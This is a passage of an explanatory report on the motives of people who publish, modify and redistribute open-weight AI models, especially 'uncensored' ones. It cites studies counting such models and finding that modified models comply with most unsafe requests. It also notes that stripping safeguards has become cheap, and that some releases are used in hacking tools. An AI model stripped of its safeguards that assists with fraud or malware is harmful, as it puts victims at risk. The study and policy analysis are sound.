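# Motives of people who release or redistribute AI models on principle

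## Who releases or redistributes AI models on principle?

Releasing an AI model means putting its weights where anyone can download them. The weights are the learned numbers, usually billions of them, that make up a trained model. A person who has them can run the model on their own hardware and change how it behaves. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released these "open-weight" models. A less visible population has grown around these releases, mostly individuals and small groups who alter the models, compress them, and copy them to new accounts and sites. Some of these people earn money from it or work for a firm that gains from it, and some are criminals. Others do it on principle, meaning they would justify it as a duty, a right or a public good.

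A government or hosting site that wants fewer copies of a model in circulation can try to deter people from releasing it by making release more difficult, closing their accounts or creating legal risk, or it can try to persuade them not to. Whether either approach would work depends on why people release models. Someone who publishes despite expecting to lose an account calls for a different response from someone who never thought the model could hurt anybody.

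### What a release is

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, compares a model's weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training is the long process of adjusting them until the model produces the outputs its developer wants. After training, the weights are fixed numbers, and running the model means passing a user's text through them.

A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model from its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a flaw for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for the British government, explains why releasing the weights permanently ends that control. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, can delete a page, which stops many casual users, but they cannot remove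 copies that people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A releaser who has second thoughts can therefore withhold future models but cannot withdraw those already released.

Open-weight is a weaker term than open source, although many people use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open source software, asks that an AI system have openly licensed weights and code, along with its training data or a sufficiently detailed account of that data. Meta's Llama models don't meet this standard because Meta restricts their use and does not publish their training code. Models like Llama have become the norm. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed Hugging Face's download history and found that models with available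 training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Once weights are public, other people can build on them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually at small cost, to do something like handle a minority language or draft legal documents. A Meta developer told Linåker, Osborne and colleagues that people had fine-tuned and re-uploaded Llama models about 60,000 times (*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

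Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which just fits on a good consumer graphics card, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a cheap laptop. The compressed model loses some accuracy but is usually still good enough for everyday use.

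People who alter an AI model so that it seldom refuses requests call the result "uncensored," while critics call it "safety-stripped."

### First publishers, producers and redistributors

The people who put weights into circulation do three different jobs, and the cost of entry differs enormously between them.

First publishers release a model that nobody outside its developer could previously download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing the leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developing them is work for large companies. Smaller models are still too large a project for one person and need an institution. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and its partners used 800,000 hours of taxpayer-funded processor time to train Teuken-7B. The BigScience Workshop drew more than a thousand contributors from 250 organizations to build its model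 BLOOM, and it also needed a French state supercomputer and a company, Hugging Face, to coordinate the work. The other way to become a first publisher is to obtain, through a theft or a leak, weights that a company meant to keep private. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doubts that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

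Producers take a published model, alter it and publish the result. They may add a language or a writing style, or make the model uncensored. Researchers have counted the makers of uncensored models most closely. Altering a model costs far less than developing one. In 2024 one research team removed most of the safeguards from a large Llama model for less than $200, about a millionth of what a leading model costs to develop. The work has since become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it once took a senior data scientist and now takes an internet connection and a laptop worth about $400.

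Redistributors copy, compress or mirror models that other people have made. The work requires storage, bandwidth and patience more than expertise. A typical redistributor downloads a new model from its producer's public page, converts it into several compressed formats for different kinds of computer, and uploads the results under their own account. Some take requests from users. Most of this activity has nothing to do with safeguards. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who compress and repackage ordinary models for people with ordinary machines. Redistributors process uncensored models in the same way, though these make up only 6% of the output of one of the largest redistributors. An observer can infer little from such an account about what its owner thinks of refusals.

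Different people produce uncensored models and redistribute compressed copies of them, so if the producer or a platform deletes the original, the copies stay up on accounts the producer does not control. The redistributors need not agree with the producer about anything, or even be in contact with them.

### How many people and how many models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, gives the fullest count of uncensored models, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The firm searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, crawled every page of 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific, and collected 17,727 candidates. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them, and about 30% turned out to be irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models (roughly 2.4 for each original),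 several hundred blends of existing models, and a smaller number of datasets.

At least 1,055 accounts produced these models, and at least 1,011 redistributed them. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed, so there were around 1,800 distinct accounts in total. About 61% of producers published a single uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals. Redistribution is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Production rose steeply after late 2025, when a tool that automates the work appeared.

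These numbers are less certain than they look. GPT-5 sorted the candidates in one pass, and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand or measure how many models it missed or misfiled. The firm searched for models only on Hugging Face, which leaves out Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, private collections and direct file-sharing. It crawled the known prolific accounts in full but found the others by keyword, which probably makes the field look more concentrated than it is. The number of accounts also may not match the number of people, because one of the large redistributors is a community of some 4,000 members and one enthusiast could run several accounts.

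A second study approached the same material from a different side, asking also whether the models do what their makers advertise. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 relevant repositories (a repository is a project page with its files) under 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face as of September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total takes in some models that people built for fiction. Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests, on matters such as fraud, disinformation and physical harm, to 20 modified models and to 5 that still had their original safeguards. The unmodified models complied, fully or in part, with 19.2% of the requests on average. The modified ones complied with 80.0%. (A preprint of the study gave 18.8% and 74.1%, and the second of those figures still circulates.)

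GPT-5 graded the answers here too, but Sokhansanj labeled 300 of them by hand and the two agreed on compliance in 99.7% of cases, so the scoring is probably sound. The samples are weaker. The comparison group had only five unmodified models, and one of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests; without it the group's average would be about 14%. The 20 modified models were recent and relatively large examples of their families, not a random sample. The test also measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer would help anyone commit a crime. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gap of 60 points, and the gap did not depend on the size of the model. Producers who call their models uncensored are mostly describing them correctly.

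Other counts differ because researchers used different criteria. According to 10a Labs, Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified about 11,000 uncensored models. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported more than 6,500 on the platform in July 2026, based on uploaders' tags.

By any of these counts, uncensored models are a small share of open-weight models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs identified are about 0.6% of the total. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored repositories combined, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model from Alibaba. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one person may download the same file many times and copies passed between friends aren't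 counted.

It is less clear how much people rely on the compressed copies. 10a Labs argue that compression is what makes a model usable in practice, and they point to the many applications that fetch models through Ollama, a service that installs a compressed model with one command. In Sokhansanj's data, repositories with a compression label make up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads. The 10.1% looks too low, because uploaders often omit the label and Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single account that specializes in compressed copies.

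### Where principle ends

Developers release models for quite different reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives a business reason for publishing Llama: "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin", so that Llama gets better. A company that opens a model to win customers, recruit engineers or weaken a rival can be expected to close the next one when its strategy changes. A developer at the National Library of Norway gave Linåker and colleagues a different reason for a similar decision: "We are paid by the government, and so we should do that." Acting on that duty counts as acting on principle, even though the developer draws a salary.

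Criminal motives also fall outside this category. Someone who sells malware tools and gives away a model to attract buyers is not acting on principle, even if the sales page talks about freedom. Many of the clearest criminal cases, however, involve people who release no model. 10a Labs describe a GitHub user who maintains two hacking tools, one billed as a malware generator, on top of an uncensored model that somebody else made. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications that the firm linked to uncensored models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. These figures describe how people use the models after release. A producer may sincerely believe in sharing and still supply a criminal. The resulting harm may bear on whether the release was right, but it does not make the producer's motive criminal.

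A volunteer who converts models for strangers because they believe knowledge should be shared is clearly acting on principle, even if the work also brings thanks, new skills or a job offer. BigScience's volunteers, for example, described their project as driven by values, but they also joined to learn and to publish research.

The same model can be distributed for both commercial and principled reasons. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, including uncensored ones, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of such models. Community redistributors then made 73 further copies of it on Hugging Face. The commission was a business transaction, but the people who copied the model may have had any number of reasons, which cannot be inferred from the model itself. It therefore makes much more sense to ask whether a person released a model on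 principle than to sort models into principled and commercial ones.

### Five motives

Five motives are common among people who release or redistribute AI models on principle. Open-source purists believe everyone should be free to use, study, change and share a model, as with free software. Opponents of concentrated power want to keep a few companies or governments from having sole control of the technology. Defenders of free speech regard a model's refusals as censorship by its maker, and they publish models that seldom refuse. Accelerationists believe that AI should develop faster, that attempts to slow it do harm, and that releasing a model can speed it up. Hobbyists value the respect of other hobbyists, which they earn by being skilled, quick and useful.

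Standing differs from the other four motives because few people would call their own reputation a duty or a public good. This section includes it because it often accompanies the others and may keep someone uploading long after the original argument has stopped being convincing.

Most people who explain themselves at any length give several reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for making uncensored models, gave NPR one argument about speech and another about power. Weidmann complained that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable and create "a stifling intellectual climate", and warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

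Interviews by Linåker and colleagues with 17 developers from 14 projects show the same layering of motives among people who build models and datasets in the ordinary way. Developers at SCB 10X, a Thai company, wanted a model that understood Thai culture and was open to all Thai people, and they wanted Thailand to catch up with the big technology companies. One of them also said that nobody talks about a model that stays in-house. None of the 14 projects exists to make uncensored models, so the study is better evidence about first publishers than about the producers and redistributors whom 10a Labs counted.

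The people who download the models also have mixed reasons. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They found members who cared about privacy, a service that stays the same, avoiding censorship, and the pleasure of tinkering. Some insisted on strict definitions of open source, while others were content with any release they could use. These users are the redistributors' audience, and some go on to publish their own models. Because their motives are so mixed, a person may have enough reasons to carry on even after one has been answered.

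## How can a releaser's motives be identified and tested?

When a releaser gives three reasons for publishing a model, it is hard to tell which matters most. The one they mention first may just be the one that sounds best. A good test would be to remove one reason and see whether the person keeps releasing models, for instance after people stop thanking them, or after they stop believing that releases weaken large companies. Researchers have mostly had to rely instead on what releasers say about themselves and what outsiders can see them do.

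### What releasers say

People who write manifestos, or who explain themselves to a reporter as Weidmann did to NPR, choose when to speak and to whom. They want to persuade their audience, so they give the reasons they expect to be convincing. They are also probably more committed than the typical producer, who publishes one model and may never explain why.

Manifestos are better evidence of which arguments circulate in a community, but this creates a second problem, because other members learn those arguments. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed open-source programmers. They name several texts, including Eric Raymond's essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", that gave these programmers a shared idea of who they were and what they owed one another. Some 83% of respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that the hacker community was a primary source of their identity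 ("hacker" here means an enthusiastic programmer). When a member of such a community says that code should be open, they may be stating a conviction, giving the answer that members know to give, or, often, both.

An interviewer can at least ask follow-up questions. Linåker and colleagues started from a list of widely adapted text models on Hugging Face and kept the 250 with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Community-run projects were missing from this list, so the researchers added some they already knew about. They recruited 17 developers from 14 projects, by email and through personal networks, and spoke to most of them for 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher labeled each transcript by theme, a second reviewed the labels, and the interviewees could check the results. The developers had social motives such as widening access to AI, economic motives such as recruiting staff, and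 technological motives such as making research reproducible.

Linåker and colleagues' sample leaves out people who work alone in their spare time. The researchers looked for mature projects, "beyond hobby-level", and although they had a category for individuals when they sorted the original list, all 14 projects belong to companies, institutes or organized communities. The interviewees spoke as representatives of projects named in the study, which gave them a reason to present those projects well. The researchers acknowledge this, along with the risk of faulty memory and the absence of failed projects. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which runs one of the 14 projects.

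Some of the testimony is secondhand, such as a guess by a developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that half of China's very large open-source AI community are doctoral students "with full passion". Safety hardly came up in the interviews, which Linåker and colleagues call striking. Their questions covered collaboration, motives and governance, so the developers may seldom think about misuse, or they may have said nothing because nobody asked. The difference matters to anyone hoping to persuade them, because developers who have never considered the harm a model could do might listen to an argument that those who dismissed it have probably already heard.

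People on a forum write for one another rather than for a researcher. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that members of r/LocalLLaMA wrote between March 2023 and January 2025. This was too much to read, so they used software to group the posts into 56 topics, kept the 23 that were relevant to their questions, and favored the posts with the most comments. That left 134 posts and 2,270 comments for close reading. One researcher labeled all of them by theme and discussed the difficult cases with the rest of the team.

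Lee and colleagues mainly asked why people adopt open models, and most of what they read came from users. Only a small part of it concerns why members share their own work. In 28 passages the person was addressing a problem that many members had, in 19 they wanted feedback, and in just 3 they described themselves as giving something back. These counts don't measure how common any view is, because the researchers picked the topics and busy threads tend to be about whatever people like to argue about. The researchers labeled 284 passages as being about tinkering and 34 as being about censorship, but both numbers would have been different if they had chosen other topics. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general population, and members have other members to please when they post.

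Neither study sampled the makers of uncensored models as a group, and only two of the posts that Lee and colleagues list announce a model with "uncensored" in its name. Evidence about these makers' motives therefore comes mainly from a few prominent ones who have explained their reasons, and from what the others do.

### Surveys of open-source programmers

The best-measured comparison group is people who write open-source software. They also give away work that others can copy and alter, often without pay, and researchers have surveyed them for more than twenty years. But unlike model releasers, they have hardly anyone trying to stop them, so the surveys provide little evidence of how they would react to a penalty.

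Lakhani and Wolf drew their sample from SourceForge, a large host of open-source projects at the time. Their invitations reached 2,103 developers in 2001 and 2002, and about a third (684) gave usable answers. Each respondent could choose up to three reasons from a list. The most common was needing the software themselves, at work or outside it (58.7%), followed by the intellectual stimulation of writing it (44.9%) and the chance to improve their skills (41.3%). The belief that source code should be open was chosen by 33.1%, and a feeling of obligation to contribute because they used such software by 28.6%. Only 11.0% chose their reputation in the community.

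Many respondents combined these reasons, so Lakhani and Wolf used a statistical method to sort them into four groups with similar answers. In the smallest group, with 19% of the sample, 83% felt an obligation to contribute and 64% believed that code should be open. People in the other three groups mostly needed the software for work, needed it for themselves, or enjoyed the challenge and wanted to learn. This suggests that roughly one programmer in five contributed mainly on principle, though another method might have grouped people differently.

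The format of the question has a large effect on the answers. For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues put similar questions to 242 contributors in 2020, but let them agree or disagree with each of 21 statements. On average, 91% agreed with the statements about fun, 85% with those about altruism and 80% with those about kinship, meaning attachment to the group. Respondents could agree with a noble reason and with all the others too. When people can choose only three reasons, fewer choose principle. Gerosa and colleagues compared the order of the reasons, not the raw percentages, with earlier surveys and found that social motives and reputation had become more common. But they had recruited 46% of their respondents through Twitter and 19% through their own contacts, and people who answer a survey on social media may well have stronger social motives than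 average.

Motives also change over time. Gerosa and colleagues asked people why they had started contributing and why they continued. Experienced contributors had often moved toward altruism, while newer ones had moved toward career, fun, kinship and learning. *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms* found that most people in two software communities joined because they needed some improvement to the software, and left once they had it. For the small number who stayed, the work became a hobby. If model releasers are similar, the reason someone gives for their first upload may be weak evidence of why they are still uploading two years later.

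### What releasers do

Researchers can check people's stated reasons against how much they work. Lakhani and Wolf asked how many hours each person had spent on the project in the past week, then used a regression to estimate how those hours varied with several factors at once. Feeling creative had the strongest association with long hours. The associations for being paid and for liking the team were each about half as strong, and the one for caring about reputation was about a third as strong. The belief that code should be open was not a significant factor, although three times as many people had chosen it as had chosen reputation.

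The model explains only 18% of the variation in hours, so I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from it.

The reputation result was barely statistically significant, and the respondents estimated their own hours. Everyone in the sample was also already contributing. A belief could determine whether someone joins a project without affecting how long they then work on it, and the decision to join or quit is what matters to anyone trying to prevent releases.

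In *Motivation and Sorting in Open Source Software Innovation*, Belenzon and Schankerman (2008) inferred motives from records of who had contributed code to which projects, not from stated reasons. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Different types of programmers sorted strongly into different projects according to license, size and whether a company sponsored the project. Belenzon and Schankerman concluded that intrinsic motivation and reputation both played a key role, and that returning favors mattered less. Since the analysis of working hours also found that reputation was a motive, people who list their own reasons probably understate it.

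The behavior of people who release AI models is harder to interpret. In their introduction, 10a Labs promise an account of the motivations behind uncensored models, but their results describe behavior. For example, uncensored models make up 80% of the largest redistributor's output. This may reflect a commitment to free speech or what users ask for, since the account takes requests from the public, in some 3,000 discussions so far. Another large account selected models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Its owner clearly wanted uncensored models in particular, but could have wanted them on principle, for the downloads or out of personal taste. Many producers stopped after a single model, perhaps because they had satisfied their curiosity or made the one model they needed.

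Behavior can sometimes rule out an explanation. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored production in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The large producers' choices are evidence against a political preference as the cause of this rise. One takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones. 10a Labs concluded that producers mostly chose Alibaba's Qwen models because they were widely used and available.

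Two motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different choices. Someone who uploads for recognition should prefer popular models and lose interest when the attention fades. Someone who objects to refusals has little reason to alter a model that seldom refuses. A new rule or tool can provide a sharper test, because it makes releasing a model easier or harder while leaving people's beliefs roughly unchanged.

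### A model of the decision to release

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole treated contributing to open-source software as a matter of costs and benefits. In their account, which Lakhani and Wolf summarize, a programmer contributes as long as the benefits exceed the costs. The benefits may be immediate, such as pay or a program the person needs, or may come later, such as better skills and job offers. For people who release AI models on principle, the calculation also needs the value they place on a cause and the risk of a penalty. A simple version is that a person releases a model when

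m + wq > c + pL

The private reward, m, is whatever the person gets out of releasing the model, including enjoyment, thanks and useful experience. The weight they give to their cause is w, and q is how strongly they believe that this release serves it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certainly). The product wq is the value of the release to the cause, as the person sees it. The factors against release are c, the effort and money it takes, and the expected penalty, pL, where p is the chance of a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of an account, and L is its size.

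A government or hosting site can discourage release by making it more laborious (c), catching more of the people who break a rule (p), or punishing them more severely (L). Persuasion acts on q or w. An opponent of concentrated power might come to think that releasing a model does little to weaken large companies, which lowers q. Or they might still think it works but decide that other people's safety matters more, which lowers w.

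Suppose a hobbyist enjoys the work a good deal and cares a little about openness, with m = 3, w = 2, q = 0.5 and c = 1. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. The reasons to release add up to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 and the reasons against add up to 1, so the hobbyist releases. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of size 40, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The reasons against then add up to 5, and the hobbyist stops.

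An opponent of concentrated power gets less enjoyment from the work but cares far more about the cause, with m = 1, w = 20, q = 0.5 and c = 1. The reasons to release add up to 11, so the same penalty doesn't change the decision. If an argument reduces q to 0.1, the total falls to 3. The person would still release without the penalty, because 3 is more than c, but not with it, because c and the penalty add up to 5.

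| Person | Reasons to release (m + wq) | Without the penalty (cost 1) | With the penalty (cost 5) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Hobbyist, q = 0.5 | 4 | Releases | Stops |
| Hobbyist, q = 0 | 3 | Releases | Stops |
| Opponent of concentrated power, q = 0.5 | 11 | Releases | Releases |
| Opponent of concentrated power, q = 0.1 | 3 | Releases | Stops |

The second row shows that arguing with the hobbyist about openness would not stop them, because the enjoyment would outweigh the effort even if they gave up the cause entirely. The penalty and the argument together stop the opponent of concentrated power, but neither does alone. Stopping this person by penalty alone would take an expected penalty of 10, which means a penalty of 100 if the chance of punishment is one in ten. Stopping them by persuasion alone would require removing all of their belief that the release helps.

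A person responds to costs if a realistic increase in c, p or L would stop them while their beliefs and values stayed the same. They respond to persuasion if a realistic change in q or w would stop them while the costs stayed the same. They respond to neither if no realistic change of either kind would stop them, although the example shows why it is worth checking both kinds together before putting anyone in that category. The changes must be realistic because, in this formula, a large enough penalty would stop anyone. If a releaser uses a pseudonym and lives where no relevant law applies, p may be close to zero, and then even a severe penalty has little effect on the result. Losing an account is a cost, but it has not stopped a releaser who opens another.

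The formula also treats its terms as independent. Psychologists have found in experiments that rewards can weaken people's interest in a task for its own sake, so adding pay to enjoyment could overstate the total. Lakhani and Wolf looked for this effect but did not find it among the programmers they studied. Pay made no significant difference to the link between feeling creative and working longer. They did not study penalties, which may have very different effects.

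### Duty and backlash

Some people regard releasing a model as a duty, like keeping a promise. They do not weigh whether it is worthwhile, and would be offended by the suggestion that they had. Psychologists call such commitments sacred or protected values, because the people who hold them refuse to trade them for money or convenience. Giving such a person a very large w would misdescribe how they think and could lead to bad predictions.

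A duty to release can have conditions. The developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that its principle is to "release whatever we are allowed to release". A legal ban would presumably end those releases, even if the fine were trivial, because the duty covers only what the law allows. The duty also depends on the government paying for the work, so the developer might see no such duty in a privately funded project. Someone who believes that all knowledge must be free, whatever the law says, has a duty without either condition. A fine or evidence about consequences probably wouldn't stop them, but an argument about what the duty requires might.

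For other people, a penalty may strengthen the case for releasing. Once q has fallen to 0.1 for the opponent of concentrated power, an expected penalty of 4 should be enough to stop them. But suppose they see the penalty as proof that the authorities fear open models, and q rises to 0.3. Their reasons to release now add up to 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, against a cost of 5, so they still release. The penalty added 4 to both the cost and the reasons to release. A penalty could also raise w by making the cause feel more urgent.

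There is some reason to expect a backlash. Lee and colleagues found forum members who saw safety regulation as a way for large companies to secure control of AI, and people who already believe this could easily take a new penalty as confirmation. But these comments about regulation, mostly from users, do not show that any penalty has led anyone to release more models. Testing this would require following the same releasers before and after a penalty is introduced. People who weigh consequences should stop releasing models as the expected penalty rises, starting with the least committed. Those acting from an unconditional duty should continue as before, and a backlash should appear as new releases from people who had been losing interest.

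## Why do open-source purists hold that models should be free to use, study and share?

Open-source purism is older than the AI models people now apply it to. The programmer Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) two years later. Its members have recorded their beliefs precisely ever since, so readers can check whether purists have a duty to release models and, if so, what that duty depends on.

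### The four freedoms

Stallman's GNU Project, which set out to build a free operating system, holds that the users of any program deserve four freedoms. The GNU Project, in *What is Free Software?*, numbers them from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your modified versions.

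Purists argue that if users don't control a program, its developer does, which gives the developer a power over them that nobody should have. People may still sell free software, because the argument isn't about price. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to source code, which the GNU Project defines as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes.

In August 2023, someone on a GNU mailing list asked whether a language model is just data or more like compiled code. Stallman (2023) tentatively replied that the answer wasn't crucial, and that developers ought to release models under a free license because models are part of what controls a system's behavior.

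Freedom 0 lets any person or organization run a program for their own purpose, whatever the developer intended. The GNU Project says that a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs doesn't violate this freedom, because nobody is stopping users from running it, and they can remove the "arbitrary nuisance code" and share the result. The passage is about ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. A developer may train a model to refuse requests but may not forbid other people to undo that training. Anyone who publishes an uncensored model is therefore exercising freedoms 1 and 3, whether or not they care about censorship.

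These principles don't oblige anyone to release anything. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* (2015), Stallman writes that keeping a program for private use "does not mistreat anyone", although its developer misses an opportunity to do good. In Stallman's view, it wrongs people to give them a program without the four freedoms, or to do their computing for them on a server they don't control. By this standard, a company may publish a new model under a free license or keep it for its own use, but it may not sell access while keeping the weights private, as the leading AI companies usually do. In March 2026 the FSF, citing copyright concerns, urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their models, training settings and source code under a free license, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026).

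Stallman argues that promising not to share software wrongs others, and that it is "evil to keep such a promise, and a lesser evil to break it". By that reasoning, a redistributor who accepted a restrictive license to download a model could conclude that they should share it anyway.

### What counts as open source AI

The founders of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted the term "open source" in 1998. The OSI's FAQ treats "free software" and "open source software" as synonyms. The GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* rejects this. It calls free software "an ethical imperative", and says supporters of open source ask how to make software better in a practical sense. The two camps approve nearly all the same programs, but someone who favors openness for its practical benefits could conclude that it lacks them in a particular case.

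The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is as strict as Stallman about use. *The Open Source Definition* forbids licenses from ruling out any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, or discriminating against persons or groups. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* gives a practical reason for the ban on discrimination: a project benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute. The OSI accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

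In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source for AI. An earlier draft listed the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", which was already familiar from open-source software. People disagreed about what counts as an AI system's source code, since nobody writes a model's weights by hand.

In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative asks for the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the system, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. The developer must also say where to find any data that other people can inspect or buy. If data has to stay private, the developer must describe it in enough detail for others to assemble a similar set, as a hospital could from its own patients' medical records. The aim is for a skilled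 person to be able to build "a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024).

The Open Source Initiative does not require developers to share all their training data, and it defends this as the only workable rule. It argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that developers who are open about their data take on a burden that secretive competitors avoid.

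Purists objected at once. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) carried a complaint by Bradley Kuhn, a free software advocate, that the OSI had made a fatal mistake by not requiring reproducibility. The FSF itself held that the training data must come with the four freedoms too. In slides for FOSDEM, a free software conference, it added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. According to FOSS Force, the FSF thinks that using a system can be ethically excusable when its data must stay private, as with personal medical data, though the system would still count as nonfree.

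The makers of uncensored models often start from families such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers have not published their training data. This supports the OSI on one point, since the weights are evidently enough for the changes these makers want. The purists have a better case on studying a model, because someone who wants to know why it is biased, or whose work it learned from, needs the data.

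Many people who call their models open meet neither standard. Gabriel Toscano, a graduate student at Duke University, collected about 20,000 Hugging Face models by searching for tags such as "open" and "open source", and presented the results in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Nearly 60% of the models labeled open had no license, and around 23% had Apache 2.0, a standard open source license. The search results were noisy, and some uploaders may have forgotten to add a license. But a purist would be unlikely to forget it, because the license grants the freedoms. Most people who call their models open are probably not strict purists.

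### Purists and pragmatists

Lee and colleagues found a similar dispute among members of r/LocalLLaMA. Some purists insisted that a model is open source only if other people can rebuild it, so its developer must publish the weights, code and data. One, a researcher, complained that "not a single paper since transformers" (the 2017 design behind modern language models) was replicable.

Other members were just as strict about the term but based their definition on the text of traditional licenses. These licenses never required a developer to open a program's icons and similar resources, as long as users could substitute their own. If weights are like icons, a developer only has to publish the code that runs a model for the system to count as open source. Lee and colleagues note that this argument treats a gap in the Open Source Definition as permission. It also has the odd result that a system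 could be open source even if nobody outside the company has the model.

The pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain one. Others pointed out that the commercial limits in licenses like Meta's are far above anything an individual would reach. Some felt people should be more grateful, since Meta didn't owe them a model. They did not mind companies having business reasons for a release if both sides gained.

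People who believe that users have a right to control their software would object to a company's conditions even if those conditions didn't affect them, and would still want open weights if a hosted service became equally private, cheap and reliable. A pragmatist has little reason to object in the first case and might stop caring about open weights in the second.

### Rights, science and security

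People who defend open models often run together three arguments, which make different demands on a developer and would fail for different reasons.

Stallman makes the argument from users' rights. It doesn't depend on free software being better, and he considers even the word "advantages" too weak, since people don't usually defend freedom by listing its advantages.

The scientific argument, that researchers should be able to reproduce one another's results, has motivated several first publishers. Linåker and colleagues report that the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the BigScience Workshop and the German project OpenGPT-X all set out to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the open. A developer at Fraunhofer IAIS said that scientific interest in an open, reproducible GPT-3 had led to OpenGPT-X's grant proposal in 2021. A lab at Ant Group tried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model because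 DeepSeek had published the weights but not the data or the training software.

This argument requires more than weights, so most open-weight releases don't satisfy it. It may not require a public release, though, because outside researchers with full access could check a result without everyone else having the model. Publishing everything may still not be enough, since the OSI concedes that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

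The security argument is that outsiders who can inspect software will find its flaws and back doors. In his 2012 essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman mentions urging armies to adopt free software for this reason. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has helped defenders more than attackers for ordinary software.

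Inspection is much less useful for models. Stallman describes a compiled program as a series of numbers that a computer runs efficiently but a person can barely understand, and weights fit the same description. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on a draft machine-learning policy for the Debian operating system, describes models as "hard or impossible to directly analyze". Volunteers can't read through the weights to find and correct a faulty line, as they could with source code. But anyone who downloads a model can still test it as much as they like, and its developer can't secretly change their copy.

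Publicly funded institutions have a further reason, an obligation to taxpayers. The developer at Fraunhofer told Linåker and colleagues that since taxpayers had paid for the computing, "it is good to give something back to the public". The National Library of Norway's principle of releasing whatever it is allowed to is similar. Neither institution needs to believe that users have a right to run the model for any purpose, because it could meet its obligation by releasing a model under a license that forbids some uses, or by publishing a dataset instead.

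### A release that nobody can undo

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the case for open source software does not carry over to the most capable AI models. They thought that models at the time were arguably not yet capable enough to do the most extreme harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but that some models in the near future would be. Their argument depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw.

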